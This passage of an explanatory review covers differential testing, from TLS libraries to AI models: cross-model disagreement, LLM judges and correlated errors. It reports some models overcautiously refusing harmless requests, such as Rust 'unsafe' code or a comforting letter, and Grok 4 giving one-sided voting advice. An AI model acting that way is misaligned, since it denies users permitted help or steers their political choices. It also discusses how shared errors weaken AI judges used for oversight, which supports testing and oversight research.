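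Ordinary testing may raise the proportion of errors that are shared. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests tend to catch the slips that only one programmer makes, leaving the misunderstandings that many programmers share. People who write tests can have the same misunderstandings. In their reply, Knight and Leveson cite an experiment by Shimeall and Leveson on eight programs, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together.

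### Reducing the overlap

A tester with a limited budget should choose implementations with separate origins. If OpenSSL is already in the comparison, a library written from scratch will probably expose more of OpenSSL's errors than LibreSSL or BoringSSL, which are both forks of it.

Using different programming languages prevents fewer shared errors than one might hope. Ron and colleagues found 419 inputs on which at least two programs failed in each of their three languages, and the circle mistake occurred in all three. Nogueira and colleagues had twelve AI models write solutions to 224 programming problems in five languages, and then simulated votes among three solutions. Voting improved reliability by 43 percent as much as it would have if the solutions had failed independently. This fell to 27 percent when all three solutions came from the same model, compared with 44 percent when they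 came from at least two models. Changing the language had a smaller effect than changing the model, and changing the wording of the prompt made almost no difference.

These percentages may make the models look more alike than they are. Nogueira and colleagues calculated the effect of independence as if all tests for a problem were equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts a shortfall whenever some tests are harder than others, even for programmers with nothing in common. To limit the influence of these differences in difficulty, Nogueira and colleagues analysed ordinary tests and edge cases separately when they measured how often pairs of solutions failed together. Pairs still failed together more often than expected on both kinds of test.

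Checking the implementations against something built in a completely different way may be more effective. Barenghi and colleagues wrote a formal grammar for X.509 certificates, generated a parser from it and ran it on 11 million certificates from the web. The parser rejected 21.5 percent as malformed. Seven widely used TLS libraries each accepted between 631,000 and 1,156,000 of the malformed certificates. Comparing the libraries with each other would miss any malformed certificate that all seven accepted, but the generated parser can still catch it. The grammar can also contain mistakes, but they are less likely to match those in hand-written parsers.

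Metamorphic relations can also expose some shared errors. In another study, Paul Ammann and John Knight suggest moving or rotating the coordinate system for a program whose answer should depend only on the relative positions of points. If the answer changes, the program is wrong, even if every other program's answer changes in the same way. But this doesn't help with the circle mistake, because rotating three points doesn't change the size of the circle through them.

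## Comparing AI models when no reference answer exists

A tester can give the same question to several AI models as easily as they can give the same certificate to several TLS libraries. If the question has only one correct answer, a disagreement still shows that at least one model is wrong. But many questions people ask AI models have no single correct answer. Even when there is one, it can be hard to tell whether two models disagree or have only worded the same answer differently.

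### Neural networks that check one another

Researchers first compared neural networks that produce simple outputs, such as a label for a picture or a steering angle. A neural network is made of many small computing units called neurons. Its behaviour depends on numerical weights that a training program adjusts to fit a large set of examples, so nobody writes down its rules.

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) tested 15 networks, three for each of five datasets. The networks read handwritten digits, named objects in photographs, steered a car, or detected malicious PDF files and Android apps. Labelling test inputs by hand is slow, so the study checked the three networks for each task against one another, using them as "cross-referencing oracles".

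Ordinary code coverage is useless for guiding such tests. In most of the networks, a single random input ran all of the code but activated fewer than 10 percent of the neurons. Pei and colleagues therefore measured neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output rose above a threshold in at least one test.

Networks do have one advantage over TLS libraries. Their outputs change smoothly with the input, so a program can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the result. DeepXplore starts with an input x that all the networks put in the same class, c. It picks one network, j, at random and changes the input in small steps to increase

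Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x)[c] − λ₁F_j(x)[c] + λ₂f_n(x).

F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to class c, and f_n(x) is the output of a neuron n that no test has activated yet. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. Increasing the sum keeps the other networks predicting class c, pushes network j away from that prediction and activates neuron n. DeepXplore limits its changes to the input to keep it realistic. For example, one setting only lets it make a picture lighter or darker.

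On average, DeepXplore took less than a second on a laptop to find an input that exposed an error. In one case, a self-driving network correctly turned left on a road, but turned right into the guardrail when the picture was slightly darker. Darkening a picture doesn't change the direction of the road, so the network that changed its answer is probably the one that is wrong. Testers using Frankencerts had no similar clue about which library was wrong.

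However, the three driving networks were variants of one Nvidia design and were trained on the same driving data, so they could easily make the same mistakes. Pei and colleagues retrained networks on the inputs DeepXplore had found, since there was no faulty line of code to correct. This improved accuracy by up to 3 percent.

### What does not carry over from protocols

Language models are harder to compare than image classifiers because they produce free text. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) calls language models "oracle-deficient systems" because tests that require an exact, repeatable output and a complete specification often don't suit them.

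| | Protocol implementations | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for the output | One shared specification, with some gaps | Usually none that fixes one output |
| Same input again | Normally the same verdict | Often a different answer |
| Comparing two outputs | Compare verdicts or error codes | Decide whether two texts mean the same |
| Independence | Separate code, though some of it has a common origin | Separate training, often on overlapping data |
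| Cause of an error | Usually code that a person can read | Weights that a person can't read like code |

A language model can answer the same question differently each time because it produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token is usually chosen at random. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one according to those probabilities. Suppose a model gives the answer 1941 a probability of 60 percent and 1942 a probability of 40 percent. If a tester asks the question twice, the two answers will differ 48 percent of the time. A difference between single answers from two models is therefore weak evidence that the models differ.

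The tester can use greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable token. This makes the answers more repeatable but hides when the model was almost evenly split between tokens.

### Making answers comparable

The simplest way to make models' answers comparable is to ask for a fixed form of answer, such as yes or no, one of four options, or a number. A script can then compare the answers as it would compare accept and reject. This loses information, because two models may both answer no for different reasons, just as two libraries may reject a certificate because of different fields. It also forces a yes or no when the right answer is "it depends".

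For free text, the tester can draw several answers from one model and group them by meaning. One such method, semantic entropy, uses a second model to judge which answers are equivalent, so "1941" and "It was in 1941" fall into the same group. The score is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. With ten answers, the score is 0 if all mean the same, and about 0.61 if seven are "1941" and three are "1942". A high score is a warning that the answer may be wrong, but a model that gives the same wrong answer every time also scores 0.

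Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, added other models to catch these repeated errors. They measure how similar two answers are in meaning and calculate three quantities:

- *Own variation* is 1 minus the average similarity between the model's own answers.
- *Total uncertainty* is 1 minus the average similarity between the model's answers and the other models' answers.
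- *Cross-model disagreement* is total uncertainty minus own variation.

For simplicity, let the similarity be 1 if two answers give the same year and 0 if they don't. If a model always answers 1942 and the others always answer 1941, its own variation is 0 and its total uncertainty is 1, so cross-model disagreement is 1. If the model instead answers 1941 half the time and 1942 the other half, its own variation and total uncertainty are both 0.5, so cross-model disagreement is 0. The subtraction removes the part of the difference that is due to the model's own randomness.

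A program can compute such scores without knowing the correct answers, but researchers need questions with known answers to measure how well the scores detect errors. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and scores that rank every wrong answer above every correct one give 1.

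Hamidieh and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. To keep the number of answers equal, they compared ten answers from one model with two from each of the five models. Total uncertainty had a higher average AUROC than own variation on every task. The gain was largest, at 0.13 to 0.15, on two sets of questions and on translation from German. Cross-model disagreement also helped where own variation is least informative. Among the 5 percent of answers with the lowest own variation, it was clearly higher for wrong answers than for correct ones.

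The disagreement part of the score did worst on summaries of news articles, because two good summaries can differ a lot. It worked best when the correct models gave nearly the same answer and the wrong ones gave different answers. Another language model graded the answers, so some of the grades may be wrong.

### Cross-model perplexity

Drawing several answers from several models takes a lot of compute. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) use one answer from one model and have a second model process it once. Jana also co-wrote the earlier frankencerts and DeepXplore papers.

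One model, the generator, answers a question x with the tokens y₁ to y_T. The second model, the verifier, writes nothing. It processes the question and the answer, and at each position it computes the probability it would have given to the token the generator chose. Cross-model perplexity (CMP) combines these probabilities:

CMP(x, y) = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ₌₁ᵀ log p_v(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)).

Here p_v is the probability the verifier assigns to a token, given the question and the earlier part of the answer. CMP is 1 if the verifier assigns every token a probability of 1, and rises as those probabilities fall.

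In Gorbett and Jana's example, the generator, Llama-3-8B, answers 1942 when asked what year the United States entered the Second World War. The verifier, Qwen2.5-7B, gives that token a low probability, say 0.02. If the year is the whole answer and counts as one token, CMP is 1/0.02 = 50. If the generator had answered 1941 and the verifier had given that a probability of 0.9, CMP would be about 1.1, so the tester can see that 50 is suspicious without knowing the right year.

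The generator's own probabilities may give no warning, since it may have rated 1942 as almost certain. Gorbett and Jana therefore compared CMP with the generator's entropy, which measures how widely the generator spreads its probability over possible tokens. They used seven models from five families, with between 270 million and 8 billion weights, and up to 2,000 questions from each dataset:

- MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.
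- TriviaQA has general-knowledge questions, which the researchers asked both with and without a text containing the answer.
- GSM8K has school mathematics problems that take several steps.

On MMLU, CMP had a mean AUROC of 0.73 over 15 pairs of models, compared with 0.59 for the generator's entropy, and it was better in 12 of the pairs. In the most striking pair, Qwen-7B checked OLMo-7B's answers and CMP had an AUROC of 0.90, while OLMo's own entropy scored 0.50, which is chance level.

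An AUROC of 0.73 means that CMP ranks a wrong answer as more suspicious than a correct one 73 percent of the time. Someone who can check only some of the answers can use this ranking to decide where to start. But the ranking is much weaker evidence of an error than a disagreement between two TLS libraries about a rule with one correct result.

### Where the signal is weak

Gorbett and Jana also tried methods that required more computation. The table gives mean AUROCs for the pairs in which the verifier's accuracy exceeded the generator's by more than five percentage points, so its MMLU figures differ slightly from those above.

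| Method | MMLU | TriviaQA with text | TriviaQA without text | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's entropy | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Semantic entropy, ten answers | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Verifier answers the question itself | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

The method in the last row is ordinary differential testing. The verifier writes its own answer, and a script checks whether the two answers match. This method beat CMP on all four tests, and by a wide margin on GSM8K, where the final answers are numbers and easy to compare. CMP uses less compute when answers are long, because the verifier doesn't have to write one, but it saves very little on MMLU, where an answer is a single token.

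The figure for GSM8K is high partly because the verifiers were good. Qwen-7B solved 90 percent of the problems, while most of the models it checked solved between 5 and 61 percent. When a verifier this much stronger disagrees with a model, the verifier is usually right, and a tester who can afford to run it might use its answers instead. Gorbett and Jana suggest using CMP to decide which questions to send to the stronger model.

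A stronger verifier wasn't always necessary. On MMLU, CMP's success barely correlated with how much more accurate the verifier was than the generator (0.12), and some of the best results came from models of similar size but different families. On TriviaQA with the text, the correlation was 0.63, perhaps because a verifier can't recognise a wrong answer if it doesn't know the facts the generator is missing. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B there, CMP's AUROC was 0.42, worse than guessing, while Mistral's own entropy reached 0.85. The two models were almost equally accurate, and Gorbett and Jana attribute results like this to failures that the models share.

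Wording can also affect CMP, because a verifier that would have phrased a correct answer differently gives the generator's words a low probability. A related score measures the verifier's entropy at each token instead. It is less sensitive to phrasing and did better on TriviaQA with the text.

Another problem is that CMP averages over all the tokens, so one wrong token raises it less in a long answer. If the verifier gives nine tokens a probability of 0.9 each and the tenth, a wrong year, 0.02, CMP is only about 1.6, compared with 50 for the year alone. Averaging doesn't fully explain the poor result on GSM8K, though. When Gorbett and Jana scored only the final number on eight pairs of models, the mean AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.62.

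No verifier was less accurate than the model it checked. All seven models are also tiny compared with today's leading ones, so CMP may work differently on large models. Hamidieh and colleagues tested their own method on factual questions with two larger models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old. Adding other models' answers raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is still not much better than guessing.

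### A wrong translation that passed its tests

Comparing models has also exposed an error in practical work. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that the software company EPAM Systems built to convert code written for Oracle's database into code for PostgreSQL, a free alternative.

The team tried a second model because it was cheaper. On one piece of code, its translation behaved differently from the usual model's. The researchers read both and found that the usual model's translation was wrong. It was the first wrong translation they had found among those their tests had accepted.

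Mistakes of this kind are easy to miss because the translated code runs without an error. For example, when a program joins text to a missing value, Oracle's database treats the missing value as empty text, but PostgreSQL makes the whole result missing. A translation from Oracle to PostgreSQL that copies the line unchanged looks right but can lose the text.

The team's automatic checks were also weaker than they seemed. PostgreSQL accepts some functions without checking that the tables and other functions they use exist, so about 78 percent of the "ok" verdicts in one measurement proved nothing. An empty translation scored better than the agent on every headline measure the team had published by then.

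Grynets and colleagues treat agreement between models as weak evidence of correctness, because models share training data and tendencies. They treat disagreement as a strong reason to look more closely, but not as proof of an error, since two different translations can both be correct. One example isn't enough to tell how many errors the method catches or how many false alarms it raises. The check took few extra resources because the team was already running the second model.

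### When there may be no correct answer

Models can differ in how they behave, such as whether they grant a risky request or add a warning. AI companies publish rules for this in documents called model specifications. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used disagreement between models to look for flaws in such rules. The team, which included Anthropic researchers, checked the specification of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI because it was the only detailed one publicly available at the time.

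The researchers started with a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty", and drew 150,000 random pairs from it. Three language models then wrote user requests in which the two values of a pair conflict. The researchers also had each request rewritten twice, with the user clearly leaning towards one value in the first version and the other value in the second. This produced more than 410,000 usable scenarios.

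In one scenario, a user who is about to speak to the company's board asks for a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs. A model has to choose between following the instruction and protecting the company from a bad decision.

Zhang and colleagues gave the scenarios to twelve models: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. To make the answers comparable, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale for each scenario, describing responses that range from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6). The scale then served to score all twelve responses on both values. The disagreement score is the larger of the two standard deviations:

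D = max(SD of the scores for value 1, SD of the scores for value 2).

The researchers counted any scenario with D of at least 1.5 as high disagreement, and over 70,000 scenarios qualified. The standard deviation is 1.5 if, for example, six models score 6 on a value and the other six score 3. A standard deviation can't exceed half the gap between the highest and lowest scores, so at least two models must be three or more points apart in each of these scenarios.

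### How well disagreement predicted flaws in the rules

The researchers next checked whether five OpenAI models followed OpenAI's specification. Three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each read the whole specification and a response. The researchers flagged the response if at least two judges found that it broke the rules or that its compliance was unclear.

| Sample of 1,000 scenarios | At least one model flagged | All five models flagged |
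|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The rise in the middle column is expected, since at least one of five very different responses is likely to break a rule. The last column is more informative. If the rules are clear and consistent, at least one of five very different responses is likely to be acceptable, so when all five fail, there may be no way to obey every rule. In a separate breakdown by level of disagreement, the share of scenarios where all five models failed rose from 0.7 percent at the lowest level to 9.7 percent at the highest.

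Zhang and colleagues conclude that disagreement strongly predicts problems in the specification. The relative increase is large, but about 95 percent of the scenarios with high disagreement among OpenAI's models had at least one response that passed. Disagreement is therefore useful for choosing which scenarios to read but unreliable for counting contradictions. A difficult request might also lead all five models to break a clear rule.

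The judges add more uncertainty. Each pair agreed on 68 to 77 percent of the responses. Their agreement beyond chance, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If a flag from a single judge had been enough, the 9.7 percent figure would have risen to 49.4 percent. One of the judges, o3, was also one of the five models being tested.

### A flaw in the rules or in a model

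Reading individual scenarios showed several reasons for the disagreements, including a contradiction in the specification. It requires models to assume that users have good intentions, but also to withhold dangerous information. If a request could serve either research or harm, answering it may break the safety rule, and refusing may break the rule about good intentions.

The specification also requires "an objective point of view" without making clear what that means. When a user asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one model's answer emphasized fairness and another's emphasized the market. The judges flagged both answers, although both contained reasonable arguments. RPKI validators differed in much the same way over the undefined word "field".

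The specification did not cover every case. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves. The judges passed every response because the specification gave them no basis for preferring the more helpful ones.

In other cases the fault was more likely in a model. One user asked for code that used the "unsafe" feature of the programming language Rust. Despite its name, this feature is a normal part of the language. Several larger models refused, while smaller ones correctly treated the request as harmless. Changing the rules wouldn't necessarily fix this, since they didn't forbid the code.

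Zhang and colleagues also looked for outliers, responses that differed by at least four points from those of nine or more of the other eleven models. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the most. When an undecided voter asked for a one-sided recommendation, Grok 4 told them to vote for Kamala Harris. Three Claude models refused to write a comforting letter in the voice of a user's dead father. The researchers treat the voting advice as a clear fault and the refusal as possible overcaution. Both count equally as outliers, because the method measures only how far a response is from those of the other models.

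Disagreement among all twelve models is also harder to interpret than disagreement among OpenAI's five. Models from different companies may differ because their rules differ, as a web server and a mail server would. OpenAI's models are meant to follow the same document, which makes them more like implementations of one protocol. But they come from one company and probably share much of their training, so they aren't independent.

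Models can all depart from the rules in the same way. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. According to Zhang and colleagues, this broke the specification's rule that models should present any point of view when asked. The researchers found the case by checking compliance. A search for disagreements would have missed it because the models all refused.

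### When a program can settle the matter

Comparison matters less when a program can check an answer directly. A proof checker, for example, verifies every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. Two models may prove the same theorem in different ways, and the checker accepts both proofs. It also rejects a faulty proof even if ten models produce it. The tester still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

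Exact calculation can supply reference answers to some questions about behaviour. In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) tested language models that explain why an automated system chose an action. They used a model checker, which analyses a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, to calculate reference answers to questions about the system, then graded the language models automatically against those answers. They hope the grades also indicate how far to trust the same models where no such description exists, which depends on the two settings being similar enough.

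When models write programs, a tester can run the programs and compare their outputs, which avoids the problem of answers that differ only in wording. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) describes a method that samples several programs from one model, runs them on the same inputs and uses the differences in their outputs to choose between them. The method treats each program as an independent attempt, which is optimistic because programs from one model often fail together, as Nogueira and colleagues found.

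Running a program shows what it does, but not whether that is what the user wanted. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) addresses this problem in tests written by a language model. Its method discards the model's predicted output and runs a previously accepted program to get the expected output. It then runs the other accepted programs and drops the test if any of them fails to finish or gives a different output. The paper warns that even unanimous agreement shows "panel agreement, not semantic truth", because the accepted programs may all have the same fault.

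For database translation, the original code provides a better check than a panel, because it still runs on Oracle's database and its output is the reference answer. Grynets and colleagues tested 216 pieces of code this way. The agent had accepted 114 of its own translations, but 25 of those were wrong or impossible to verify. In total, 108 translations were demonstrably correct, including some that the agent had marked as failures because they raised an error. These were correct because the original code raises the same error.

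When evidence conflicts, the team gives priority to the result of running the code, then to a person's label, then to an automatic check of the text, and last to a language model's judgment. In their tests, a language model used as a judge changed its verdict on 16 percent of repeated items, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

In one run, the agent marked 61 translations as failures, but only 27 had real defects. Another 14 correctly raised the same error as the original, and the rest had invalid test inputs, problems with the test system or no code to translate. Reading all 61 left five cases uncertain, and running those on the Oracle database settled them the same day.

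## When AI models agree and are wrong

EPAM's researchers treated agreement between models as weak evidence that a translation was correct. Others have used questions with known answers to measure how weak such evidence is.

### How often models make the same mistake

Public leaderboards often store each model's answer to every question, so researchers can check whether models fail in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a question wrongly. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, the average was 60 percent. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent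 for random picking.

Random picking gives a low baseline for how often wrong models agree, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose a question's three wrong options attract 60, 30 and 10 percent of the models that get it wrong. Two of those models with nothing else in common would then pick the same wrong option 46 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), compared with 33 percent if they picked randomly among the three.

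Models also tend to favour particular answer letters. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) accounts for this in a small comparison of OpenAI's gpt-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 science questions. On the 15 questions that both gpt-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 10 times (67 percent), while their letter preferences alone would have produced a match 31 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was similar, matching gpt-4.1 on 10 of 14 shared errors. Claude Opus 4.7 matched it on 6 of 12, which could be chance.

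Faulty questions add to the count of shared errors. On one of Ding's questions, the answer key gives B, but all four models answered D. If the key is wrong, the test counted four correct answers as a shared error.

More accurate models share more of their errors. On HELM, Kim and colleagues found that when one model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher, the rate of matching wrong answers was about 5 percentage points higher. Having the same developer added only 2 points. This may be because a strong model's remaining errors are mostly on the hardest questions and the faulty ones.

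Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that also uses the probabilities models give to each option. Their measure, called CAPA, is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is how often two models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities, and c_exp is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. For two models that assign the correct option an average probability of 80 percent, with four options per question, c_exp is 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or about 0.65. If c_obs is 0.75, κ is about 0.28. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more often than their accuracy explains, and the maximum is 1.

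Shared errors are harder to measure in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and found an average error correlation of 0.77. That figure probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1), so the same outcomes are subtracted from every model's forecasts. If one forecaster answered 40 percent to every question and another always answered 60 percent, their errors would have a correlation of 1.

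### Repeating a wrong answer

Many systems ask one model the same question several times and trust an answer it keeps giving. Ding tested this method on 265,000 answers collected by 53 members of a graduate computer science course, who asked a model each question 50 times. The models were three versions of gpt-4.1, which are now well behind the best models.

The largest version was the most consistent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, it gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time in 77 percent of cases. In those cases its most common answer was wrong 48 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent across all cases, so keeping only the consistent answers barely reduced the error rate.

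Part of the consistency came from the layout of the questions. When Ding reordered the answer options, the middle-sized model's accuracy fell from 50 to 29 percent. The test had only 48 questions, so the true drop could be much smaller. Both models in this test chose option D too rarely, regardless of which answer was listed there.

Repetition was still useful for saving money, because stopping once the answers had settled cut the number of samples by 60 percent without increasing errors.

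### Marking another model's work

Companies often use one language model to grade another. If the grader makes the same mistake as the model it is grading, it gives the wrong answer a good mark.

Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 questions and a weaker model on 60, and both are wrong on 15. If their wrong answers match on 9 of those 15, the judge counts those 9 as correct. It also marks as wrong the 5 answers that only the weaker model got right, so the weaker model scores 64 instead of 60. Kim and colleagues found this inflation for models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company as the judge. Models more accurate than the judge scored too low, because the judge rejected correct answers that differed from its own.

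Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and the link remained when the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 percent and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51 percent. The judge may have approved the answers it would have given itself, without recognising its relative.

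### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 305 multiple-choice questions, checked by legal experts, to 15 models without internet access. The results show what a vote can lose:

| | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one model right | 300 | 98.4% |
| Best single model right (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 276 | 90.5% |
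| Majority vote right | 257 | 84.3% |
| All 15 models right | 95 | 31.1% |

The models' average accuracy was about 75 percent. If 15 models of that accuracy failed independently, a majority would be right about 98 percent of the time. The actual majority vote was much less accurate than that, and Gemini alone would have been more accurate than the vote. The comparison favors Gemini a little, because identifying the best model required the answer key.

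When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. This figure may be too high if it includes questions that only one model missed.

All 15 models got the same five questions wrong. One asked about a government resolution that the prompt did not include. On two others the right option was "both" or "none", and models tend to pick a concrete answer instead. Manrique and colleagues describe the fourth as ambiguous and the fifth as a matter of contested doctrine. A sixth question, which only one model got right, had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". A shared error can be a sign of a bad question, much as disagreements between RPKI validators were often a sign of a bad standard.

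### Nine judges worth two votes

The gap between a real vote and an independent one can be expressed as a number of votes. If k judges have an average error correlation of r, the effective number of independent votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The formula gives k when r = 0 and 1 when r = 1. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied it to nine models from seven companies. The models read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer for each of the 1,000 questions was the most common choice among 100 people.

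The average correlation was 0.391, which makes nine judges equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for its best member. Kohli estimates that independent judges would have reached 94 percent. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2 percent.

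*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) tested a larger panel. A vote among the 32 judges beat the best single judge on only one of three sets of questions. All 32 differed from the human label on 38 questions in one set, 8 in another and 4 in the third. The paper warns that this does not prove the models share a flaw, because hard questions also lead judges to err together, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

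Kohli tried to separate the two explanations by sorting the questions into three groups according to how much people disagreed, then shuffling each model's errors within each group. The shuffled errors had a correlation of only 0.06, so human disagreement explains little of the overlap. But the sorting doesn't account for questions that are easy for people and hard for language models. Some of the errors are also debatable, since the reference answer was only the most popular choice.

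### Questions that every model gets wrong

A program that picks one of several models' answers cannot be right when all of them are wrong. If this happens on a share β of questions, neither voting nor choosing a model for each question can be right more than 1 − β of the time. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured β for up to 67 models from 21 providers.

On 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on 17, so β was 5.2 percent and the ceiling 94.8 percent. The best single model scored 83.6 percent. Choosing the right model for each problem would improve on that score, but it is hard to know in advance which model to trust. In a separate test with 15 models, a program trained to choose between them captured about 9 percent of the possible gain, and even that may have been luck. On 63 difficult programming problems, all 18 models failed on five (7.9 percent).

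Correlations between pairs of models can't reveal β. Consider two groups of three models, A, B and C, each answering four questions:

| Question | Wrong in group 1 | Wrong in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | none |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In both groups, each model is wrong on two questions and each pair is wrong together on exactly one, the number expected by chance. Every pairwise correlation is therefore zero, but β is 25 percent in group 1 and zero in group 2. A high ceiling also doesn't guarantee an accurate majority vote. The majority is right on three questions in group 1 but only one in group 2, where the lone dissenter is usually correct.

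For real AI models, pairwise correlations gave too low an estimate of how often all the models fail together. Chen fitted a standard statistical model to the correlations between all pairs of the 67 AI models. It predicted that all 67 would fail on 2.3 percent of the mathematics problems, less than half the true rate.

The question format also mattered. Chen took 79 GPQA Diamond questions that at least one model had answered correctly as multiple choice, and asked them again without the options. Every model failed on 10 of them. With four options and dozens of models, some model will often guess the right answer, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often all models lack the knowledge.

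β is the worst case for a tester looking for disagreements, because models that are all wrong may still give different answers, which the tester would notice. Ding found that wrong answers often differed from one another on competition mathematics problems, where an answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999.

### Certifying a shared error without labels

All these measurements need an answer key. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett and colleagues looked for shared errors that a tester can prove without an answer key.

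The researchers tested 15 open-weight models, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion weights, on five datasets of claims. Some were simple factual claims, and others were about a passage of text or a film review. They measured each model's verdict in two ways. The first used its text output, taking the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether the claim was true. The second used a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether a claim is true. When two models both accept a false claim, the paper calls it a false agreement.

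The method pairs each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Exactly one must be true, so two models that each accept both claims have accepted the same false claim. The share of pairs on which this happens is the consistency floor. It can't exceed the true rate of false agreement, and calculating it doesn't require knowing which claim is true. The method applies a metamorphic relation, like the check on e^x, to two models at once.

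In the paper's example, two models judge 100 pairs, each with a true claim and a false one. Both models accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true claim. The floor counts only these 6 of the 10 shared errors.

To see why the 4 stay hidden, suppose that in 80 more pairs the true claim is the only one that both models accept, and that in the last 10 pairs they accept no claim in common:

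| Claims that both models accept | Pairs | What a tester without answers sees |
|---|---|---|
| Both claims | 6 | A certain shared error |
| Only the false claim | 4 | Agreement on one claim |
| Only the true claim | 80 | Agreement on one claim |
| Neither | 10 | No shared acceptance |

The tester can't tell the 4 from the 80. If both models consistently hold that 61 is larger than 72, they accept that claim and reject its opposite, so neither contradicts itself. As far as the tester can tell, there could be anywhere from 6 to 90 shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues prove that this range can't be narrowed without assuming something about which claims are true.

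The floor is therefore least useful for the most consistent models. A model trained never to contradict itself could have a floor near zero and still share many errors with others. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, the floor certified 30 to 78 percent of the false agreements in text outputs, depending on the dataset, and 5 to 77 percent of those in probes.

Using probes instead of text outputs reduced false agreement from 13.3 to 9.1 percent of false claims, but only because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the text outputs. Disagreement between two models' probes exposed about 40 percent of the more accurate probe's errors.

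The study has several limits. Its claims came from fixed datasets, whereas a model supervising another usually checks text the other wrote. Errors may be more closely correlated in that case. The researchers also switched off reasoning in the six models that offered it. Reasoning might catch careless contradictions, but in Kohli's test it made the judges' errors more alike. The floor is also reliable only if the claims in each pair contradict each other. If both are true, a model that correctly accepts both appears to be wrong.

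### Choosing models from different families

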